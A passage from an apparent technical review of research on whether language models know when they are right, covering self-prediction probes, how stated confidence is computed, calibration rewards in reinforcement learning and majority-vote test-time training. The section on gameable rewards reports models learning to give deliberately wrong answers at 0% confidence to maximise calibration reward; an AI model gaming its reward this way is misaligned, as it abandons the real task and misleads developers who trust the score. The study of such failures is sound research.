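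Llama3-70B predicted whether its own answers would be correct with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted the same for Llama3-70B's answers with 78.2% accuracy. These accuracies are not very informative, because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly and always predicting "yes" would have done as well. The table therefore gives AUROC for three pairs of models from Xiao and colleagues and for models A and B, along with the average advantage h.

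| Models (first and second) | First, by itself | First, by the other | Second, by itself | Second, by the other | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.005 |

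In three of the four pairs, at least one model predicted the other's success better than the other did itself, and in the fourth there was a tie. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. Their figures rule out a large advantage but not a small one, because h is slightly positive in every row, although differences this small could also arise by chance with 3,500 questions.

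Showing the predictor the target's answer as well as the question made self-prediction slightly worse than cross-prediction, with h at −0.017 for the 70-billion-scale pair. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama3-70B judged its own with 0.788. The model that made a mistake usually doesn't know the right answer, but a second model may know it and so recognise the mistake. Tan and colleagues' second reader helped to detect repeated errors for much the same reason.

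Since the predictor need not be the model it predicts, it can learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own, with their answers shown. They compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record. On MMLU, the combined predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the separate ones, and it did better for all eight targets. Adding the other seven models' records raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.867 even for predicting Qwen3-8B itself.

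The combined predictor also worked on models whose records it had not been trained on. For Qwen3-32B, it reached 0.877, slightly above the 0.861 of that model's own P(True). Because an outside model a quarter of the size did at least as well, this P(True) would not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the predictor had been trained for the task and Qwen3-32B had not.

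Much of this success comes from checking answers, which is a different ability from predicting success in advance. When Xiao and colleagues added only the chosen option letter to the question, the combined predictor's accuracy rose by about 7 points. Adding the full response helped further, which suggests that an answer's wording is also evidence of whether it is right. In the version with only the option letter, removing the target model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, so knowing which model had answered helped only a little.

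The predictor transferred less well to a new set of questions than to a new model. On TriviaQA, the MMLU-trained predictor ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained one. Correcting its scale with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031. In 2022, P(IK) was also less well calibrated on new sets of questions.

### Questions on which models differ

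Most questions are poorly suited to detecting privileged knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail together. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models of similar size were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If an outside model's activations perfectly predicted whether that model would be right, they would also give the correct prediction for the target model on about 80% of factual questions, without any information about the target. Any extra information in the target's own activations could improve predictions only on the remaining 20% or so.

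They therefore compared predictions on the questions where exactly one of the two models was right. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each, they trained linear probes to predict its success from activations at the end of the question, before any answer. One probe used the target's own activations, and others used those of another model. They trained every probe on the full range of questions and restricted only the test. A probe trained only on the restricted set could have predicted the target's success by detecting the other model's failure, since on those questions the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong.

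On the full test sets, Ashuach and colleagues found, as Xiao and colleagues had, that a model's own activations generally predicted its success no better than the best outside ones. On the disputed questions, the model's own activations predicted better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual tests. They had no advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, outside activations often predicted success better.

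The factual advantage is real but very small. Ashuach and colleagues found that a probe of the model's own activations closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a fourth, larger model, the raw gains for the original three ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Gemma-2-9B gained 0.034 on TriviaQA, or 6.8% of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the model's own, averaged over layers. On the questions where self-knowledge would matter most, a probe of the model's own activations was thus barely better than chance. At the best layer, the gain rose to 0.081, but the AUROC was still only about 0.56.

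The design may also exaggerate the advantage. An outside probe learns from the full set that signs of the outside model's success usually mean the target will succeed too. This rule is wrong on every disputed question, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage compared with the target's own probe. That disadvantage arises only if activations carry model-specific signs of success, so the gap is still evidence for such signs, but its size is a poor measure of how much a model's own activations add.

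Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disputed questions are just harder. They reply that greater difficulty would reduce the performance of both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes' performance fell further. The handicap would also produce that pattern.

The results for facts and mathematics may differ because the outcome is settled at different times. A model largely recalls a birthplace while it processes the question, and the advantage for facts appeared from about the 10th to 15th layer onwards, where earlier research places factual recall. A mathematics answer depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written, so the model's activations at the end of the question can hold little more than a rough estimate of the problem's difficulty, which other models can also make.

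Even for facts, much of the probes' performance comes from detecting familiarity with the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual tests.

These two 2026 papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Someone who wants to predict errors over a normal mix of questions gains almost nothing by using the model itself, and may do better with a stronger model or a record of past results. A small amount of privileged knowledge about facts can still exist inside the shared pattern, but ordinary tests would hardly detect it.

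Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how large the shared pattern is and included more recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They compared each model's results across groups of questions with various predictions. On their capability test, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between groups was specific to a model. The average results of other models correlated with a model's own results at 0.83. The models' predictions of their own results, made after seeing the exact questions, correlated at 0.43, and their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated at 0.40.

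A model has little chance to show self-knowledge on behaviours that differ so little between models. Blandfort and Pawar also tested behaviours that differ much more, such as whether an agent breaks a company's policy. For these, up to 97% of the variation was model-specific. Still, a model's description of itself predicted its behaviour only about as well as other models' descriptions of themselves did. The leading models were not detectably better than the smaller ones in this respect. The tests looked at groups of situations and written predictions, so they can't rule out a faint signal in the activations for single questions.

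### Recall and truth

If activations do carry model-specific information about facts, it may concern whether the model has found something in memory rather than whether that something is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly complete it with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", drawing on a real and strong association between Obama and Chicago. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law.

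They call such errors associated. In an unassociated error, the model has little information about the subject and produces something plausible, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of a little-known person. To tell the two apart, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. An error counted as associated, meaning that it depended heavily on the subject, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

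Methods that detect errors from internal signals, including probes, separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, and from associated errors with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69. The second range is low partly because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the subject, as correct answers do. However, Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors also resembled correct answers in parts of the process that the definition does not involve, such as the strength of the activations at the subject's name.

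These results help explain why probes look reliable on most tests. AUROC over a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROC for each kind, weighted by its share of the errors. Unassociated errors made up 84% of all errors here, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on those and 0.60 on the others would score 0.85 overall. The mixture depends on what people ask about. For the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, about 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that internal signals mostly miss.

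The overlap also limits what a model can learn. Cheang and colleagues trained models to decline questions that led to errors while still answering the ones they got right. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of the questions that led to them. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of the questions that led to those. A model apparently has much more trouble learning to detect that it has recalled the wrong thing than that it has recalled nothing.

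### From activations to the stated number

These internal signals often seem not to influence the confidence that a model states. Cacioli trained six probes on Gemma 3 4B, and even the weakest, with an AUROC of 0.619, separated right from wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence did.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's short answer, a line break and then a request to rate confidence. Because a model's activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, any information about confidence at the line break must have formed before the model read the request.

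They intervened at the line break in several ways:

- Adding a pattern typical of high confidence to the activations there raised the rating, and a pattern typical of low confidence lowered it. The same patterns had no effect one token later.
- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question did not produce this shift.
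- Stopping the model from looking back at the line break as it wrote its rating changed about 21% of ratings. Stopping it from looking back at the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control.

Intervening at the line break worked in earlier layers than intervening where the model writes the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms an assessment just after answering, stores it, and retrieves it when prompted for it. This can't be the only route to the rating, since blocking it left most ratings unchanged. With a longer prompt, blocking it had no effect, which they attribute to the information travelling through the many tokens in between. They found similar storage in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

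They also argue that the stored assessment is more than a summary of token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained 10%. Some of that difference is expected because thousands of activation values can capture more than six numbers can. The richer assessment was also no more accurate, since stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

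Stated confidence has an internal source. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined how that source relates to the signals that predict correctness. They gave base models two prompts. One asked the model only to solve a problem, and they trained a probe to predict from the activations how often the model would succeed over 50 attempts. The other asked only for a confidence figure, and they trained a second probe to predict that figure. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and moving the activations along that direction raises the probe's prediction.

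For Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the two probes were hardly more aligned than chance. A shift in activations that indicates a better chance of success would then have little effect on the figure the model states.

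The result depends on how one finds the directions. Miao and Ungar also computed each direction as a difference between average activations, such as those on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. This gave a cosine of 0.26, a weak but real alignment. When they asked the model to state its confidence and also solve the problem, the cosine fell to −0.63, so the two directions largely opposed each other. They attribute this to reasoning that contaminates the confidence signal. But their prompt has the model state its confidence first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to solve the problem must be enough to produce the reversal.

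They then used the first probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each problem, the probe estimated the model's chance of success, and they added enough of the confidence direction to the activations to make the stated confidence match that estimate. On competition mathematics, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar describe miscalibration as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

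The experiment shows that the activations contain usable information that the stated figure leaves out, but it doesn't establish that this information is self-knowledge. The probe had to be trained on marked answers to interpret the activations. The problems also came from MATH, one of the two tests on which Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations predicted success just as well. The probe may therefore be detecting how hard a problem is for models in general.

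A corrected confidence figure also cannot be more accurate than the probe used to correct it. If a model wrongly recalled that Obama was born in Chicago, its activations would look much like those for a fact it knows. The probe would probably estimate a high chance of success, and the correction would raise the model's stated confidence in the wrong answer.

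## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Developers who have answers marked right or wrong can train a model to report better confidence figures, rather than correct the figures afterwards. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each question, each answer receives a reward score, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The result depends on what the reward measures, which is usually only whether the answer is right.

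### Why a correctness-only reward makes guessing pay

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and 0 by declining, so even a very poor guess raises its expected score. For example, guessing a random date for a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 on average.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports three attempts to get the birthday of one of its authors, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, from DeepSeek-V3. The model gave a different wrong date each time, despite being told to reply only if it knew. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Developers who want high scores on these tests therefore have a reason to produce models that guess, whatever reward they use in training.

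As Xie and colleagues argued, a correctness-only reward also pushes a model's answer probabilities towards certainty. Stated confidence, by contrast, goes wrong simply because the reward does not depend on it. A model that writes "100%" after every answer gets the same reward as one that accurately reports its chance of being right, so training never corrects the figure.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

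*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive, and answering is worthwhile, exactly when the chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

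Stating the threshold matters because no single level of caution is best for every penalty, and a model that isn't told the threshold has to guess how cautious to be. When the threshold t is stated, the best policy is always to answer whenever p is above t, which the paper calls behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates, without the model writing a percentage. The paper does not test whether existing models behave this way. It mainly proposes changes to benchmarks, and recommends adding thresholds to the well-known ones because a separate test for false statements would have little influence beside many that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

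### A reward for honest confidence

A single threshold teaches a model which side of the line an answer falls on, but gives it no reason to distinguish 55% from 95%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence c after each answer and put that figure into the reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y-(c-y)^2$$

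An answer given at 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. At 50% confidence, it earns 0.75 if right and loses 0.25 if wrong.

The second term is the squared error behind the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. As shown earlier, its average is the squared distance between the report and the true chance, plus a part that depends only on the true chance. The average reward is therefore

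$$p-\left[(c-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², so a model that reports its confidence honestly does better by choosing the likelier of two answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model reports 60%, and 0.27 if it reports 90%. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance would reduce the expected reward to at most 0.09.

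This reward is closely related to the threshold penalty. A model that states 70% confidence has in effect said that it would answer at any threshold below 70% and decline at any above it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, add up the scores it would get across all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight w(t). The rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence c are then

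$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

With a weight of 2(1−t), the first integral is 1−(1−c)² and the second is −c², which is the reward Damani and colleagues use. Other positive weights also make honesty optimal, but they change the penalty for errors at each level of confidence.

### The results on a 7-billion-parameter model

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. Answering normally requires facts from two of them. The researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence figure.

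They trained a second copy with the correctness-only reward and asked it for a confidence figure only at test time. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict when that copy was right. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions that included both needed paragraphs, and averages over six kinds of test not used in training.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unseen tasks accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
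|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model's ECE matches its error rate in both settings, as it would if the model always reported 100% confidence, and its AUROC is no better than chance. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. The harm is visible on the unseen tasks, where accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. On HotpotQA, however, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 points, which brought it closer to the model's confidence, which was already too high.

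The new reward cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Most of this improvement in calibration came from adjusting the overall level of confidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but reporting 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235. The rest came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which the model did only moderately well.

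An average ECE of 0.21 on unseen tasks is much better than 0.46 but still large, and calibration varied widely between tests. On CommonsenseQA, where every version was right about 90% of the time, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated only because it always reported confidence between 85% and 100%.

The improvement came mainly from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers had the correctness-only model write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the calibrated model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113. A reward with one threshold, which gave half a point for declining and so made answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, worked less well, with an ECE of 0.31. But that comparison is not entirely fair, because they measured this model's confidence with a prompt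 that forbade it to decline.

The method also improved calibration in other models, though by varying amounts. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 when trained with the new reward and 0.38 when rewarded for correctness alone. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the separate classifier had an equally good ECE and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Damani and colleagues matched that AUROC by first training the model on 500 example analyses written with the help of DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy on unseen tasks fell to 43.8%. This version often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-sentence warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned from mathematics problems.

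An outside replication found a larger downside. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models on mathematics with the same reward and tested them on six problem sets, including AIME.

| Correctness-only → with squared error | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

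Lee and Lee were comparing this reward with one of their own, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. But a loss of accuracy does not contradict the proof, which establishes only which behaviour earns the most reward. Training may not produce that behaviour. The shape of the reward may also contribute to the loss. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average correctness-only reward, but only 0.03 to p². The incentive to improve is therefore weaker on questions the model mostly gets wrong, and AIME has many of those.

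Their own version also requires a confidence value for the reasoning and penalises high values when the answer is wrong. It recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B (56.5%) and some of it for Llama-8B (56.7%), and lowered ECE further, to 0.18 and 0.25.

### Confidence across several answers

A calibrated model's figures can be used to weight its votes. Damani and colleagues sampled repeatedly from their HotpotQA-trained model and counted each answer in proportion to its stated confidence. Averaged over seven tests, this was more accurate than a plain majority vote and than simply taking the most confident answer. It also beat votes weighted by the probability of the text. (Other ways of weighting votes come in the next section.)

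Repeated sampling can also improve the confidence figure. In one experiment, sampling several analyses of the same answer and averaging their confidence figures improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model usually gave similar figures each time.

Another check is whether a model's confidence in competing answers adds up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the calibrated model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its totals exceeded 100%, though by less than those of the correctness-only model. A model can therefore be much better calibrated on average and still be highly confident in two contradictory answers.

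Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give several answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward applies the squared error to every answer. In one example, the model is given a patient's symptoms and answers tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On a set of diagnosis questions, one reply with three answers found more of the correct diagnoses than three separate replies from a single-answer model, and it used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. However, its first answer was right less often than the single-answer model's (43% against 55%), so the method suits tasks where a user wants a list of possibilities.

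### Rewards that a model can game

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake. If the reward is only the negative squared error of the model's stated confidence, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns −p(1−p) on average, or −0.24 when p is 60%. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly unless it is certain to be right.

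Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive in the scheme above, but not in every scheme. If the calibration term is logarithmic loss instead of squared error, an honest model earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the logarithmic loss on the stated confidence. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct, given at 10% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.230 − 0.095, or about −0.225. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, which is higher, even though logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule.

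Tan and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this. Let f(c) and g(c) again be the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence c. An honest model earns V(p) = p f(p) + (1−p) g(p). If honesty is optimal, a tiny change in the stated figure makes no difference to the average, so the only effect of a slightly higher p is to turn some wrong answers into right ones:

$$V'(p)=f(p)-g(p)$$

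Answers that are more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward if a right answer never scores lower than a wrong one given with the same confidence. The reward for a right answer, f, rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong answer, g, falls, so this condition only needs to be checked near zero confidence. The table checks it for four reward functions. The last column gives the chance of success below which a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

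| Reward | f(c) − g(c) | Deliberate error pays below |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | 2c | never |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 4c − 1 | 50% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 1 + ln(c/(1−c)) | 65% |
| Squared error alone | 2c − 1 | 100% |

Early evidence was mixed on whether models exploit such a gap. Damani and colleagues built a small task in which a model sees up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The model can also reply −1, which is always wrong. When trained with logarithmic loss, it soon replied −1 at 0% confidence to nearly everything, which gave it a perfect ECE and an accuracy of zero. With squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with logarithmic loss showed no sign of exploiting the gap and was right 59.5% of the time.

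Tan and colleagues then found gaming on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on two sets of math problems (BigMath and DeepMath), on HotpotQA, and on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed.

| Accuracy (%) | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Missing sources, easy | Missing sources, hard | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
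| Correctness only | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 65.7 |
| Minus squared error | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 65.0 |
| Minus twice the squared error | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 65.1 |
| Minus logarithmic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 64.7 |
| Squared error alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The break-even points explain much of this pattern. On HotpotQA the model's chance of being correct was usually above 50% or 65%, and it kept trying. On DeepMath its chances were mostly near or below those levels, and it stopped trying altogether. Where sources were missing, it gave up mainly on the hard questions. With twice the squared error, it lost more than half of its correct answers on those but only about a sixth on the easy ones. The hard BigMath problems do not fit this explanation, because the model had only about a 32% chance of being correct but mostly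 kept answering. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds the loophole.

Some of this behaviour resembles sensible caution. The models often replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a user might prefer to a guess when the sources are missing. Doubling the squared error makes an attempt with honestly reported confidence worthwhile only if the chance of being correct is above 50%, the same threshold that a one-point penalty for errors sets. But nobody chose that threshold, and on DeepMath the model also gave up on problems it could have solved about half the time.

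Developers can also close the loophole in logarithmic loss. Tan and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which gives right answers at least as much reward as wrong ones at any confidence above 1/203, or about 0.5%. Their model showed no sign of gaming the reward, even on DeepMath. As a precaution, they suggest limiting stated confidence to that range.

A reward that cannot be gamed can still give poor results. One of their schemes punishes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence and passes the test above, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1% with it. Among the schemes that passed, those with lighter penalties for overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models, so the choice of reward affects whether the remaining errors lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

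Training can also apply the calibration reward only to the text outside the answer. Damani and colleagues started with a model already trained for correctness. When they applied squared error alone to the whole reply, accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence figure, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. However, the AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right but not on which questions.

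### Teaching a model to state what its samples show

With reinforcement learning, a model learns to report good confidence scores by trial and error. A developer can also compute the scores in advance from repeated samples and train the model to state them, so that one reply provides some of the information that ten replies would.

Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times at temperature 0.7. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if none of the answers were correct to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence. This method requires grading the answers because the targets are based on how many were correct, not how many agreed.

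Cacioli registered the plan in advance, including a rule that kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. After training, AUROC on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The rule had removed almost every example of low confidence, because the model usually got a question right either ten times out of ten or not at all. With nearly every target at 95%, the model could fit its training data by writing 95% for every question.

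In a second attempt, not part of the registered plan, Cacioli put back the 893 excluded questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from first-token entropy. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the gain came from matching the targets to the questions and not just from practice in writing them.

The trained model almost always reported either 95% or 5% confidence. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and its answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. These gaps of about 17 to 18 points imply an ECE of roughly 0.18, less than half of what the original model's near-constant certainty would give. Accuracy was again lower than the original model's, at 49.7%. The drop was almost the same in both attempts, so training on wrong answers was probably not its main cause. The study covers one small model and one training run, and the successful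 version still needs a registered replication.

Using true vote shares as targets would remove the need for marked answers, but it would also train the model to be highly confident in errors it repeats. In Cacioli's data, the model failed all ten times on 729 of the 2,000 questions. If all ten wrong answers to a question agreed, its target would rise from 5% to 95%.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

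Majority answers can also replace known correct answers in the reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to each question, takes the most common one as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. It samples again after each update, so the labels change as the model does. The model is trained on the test questions without their answers.

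The gains were large in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500, the method did nearly as well as training on the true answers. Trained models also beat the original model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied the first labels. This is possible because what a model learns on one question can improve its answers, and therefore its labels, on others.

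The method can work even when many labels are wrong, because a wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0 if it doesn't match the label. For example, if the true answer is 5 and the label is 7, an answer of 9 gets 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total on average, so most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label.

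However, that 92% makes the method look better than it is. When the label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and every correct answer gets 0. The only correct rewards on such a question are the zeros given to other wrong answers, and these don't favour the right answer, which also gets 0. Part of the gain may instead come from the model learning to finish in time and put its answer in the expected form, which it can do even when some labels are wrong. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, training cut the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average reply from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072.

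Rewarding the majority answer can raise the model's confidence even when that answer is wrong. Take the two questions used earlier to explain the vote margin, and suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. On the first question, the right answer starts with 35% of the samples, with the rest scattered among many wrong answers, and rises to 81% after three rounds. On the second, a wrong answer starts ahead of the right one by 45% to 35%, and after three rounds it leads by 87% to 8%. The model is now highly consistent on both questions, so its vote share can't be used to tell that its majority answer to the second is wrong.

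*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes from round to round. It uses an outside tool to check answers before they become labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise relies more on ruling answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that keeping only the winning answer discards the information in the other samples, some of which may be right. A stricter rule for agreement would remove weak majorities but not unanimous errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still had no formal account of when such labels are reliable.

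Some developers skip the vote and reward the model's certainty directly, for example by giving a higher reward when its next-token probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with three rewards of this kind for about six passes through a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose sharply during the first pass and later fell under all three, while replies grew longer. Two of the rewards led the model to repeat itself without solving the problem. The third led it to add unrelated questions after its answer, apparently because it could write about them with high certainty.

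That third reward also made the model more certain of both its right and wrong answers. During training, the rewards were almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so a developer without labelled answers could not have used them to tell when the model began to get worse. Ghimire and colleagues stabilized training by adding a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning.

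## Using confidence to weight votes and limit sampling

An ordinary majority vote counts a hesitant answer as much as a confident one. In a weighted vote, each sampled answer counts according to a weight, usually the model's confidence in it. If chain i ends in answer aᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Suppose that five chains for the cyclist problem end in 40, 40, 40, 25 and 25, with confidence of 50%, 50%, 40%, 90% and 80%. An ordinary vote returns 40, which is wrong. Weighting each vote by its confidence gives 25 a total of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and 40 a total of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the weighted vote returns 25. If the model had been more confident in the wrong chains, weighting would have increased 40's share of the vote.

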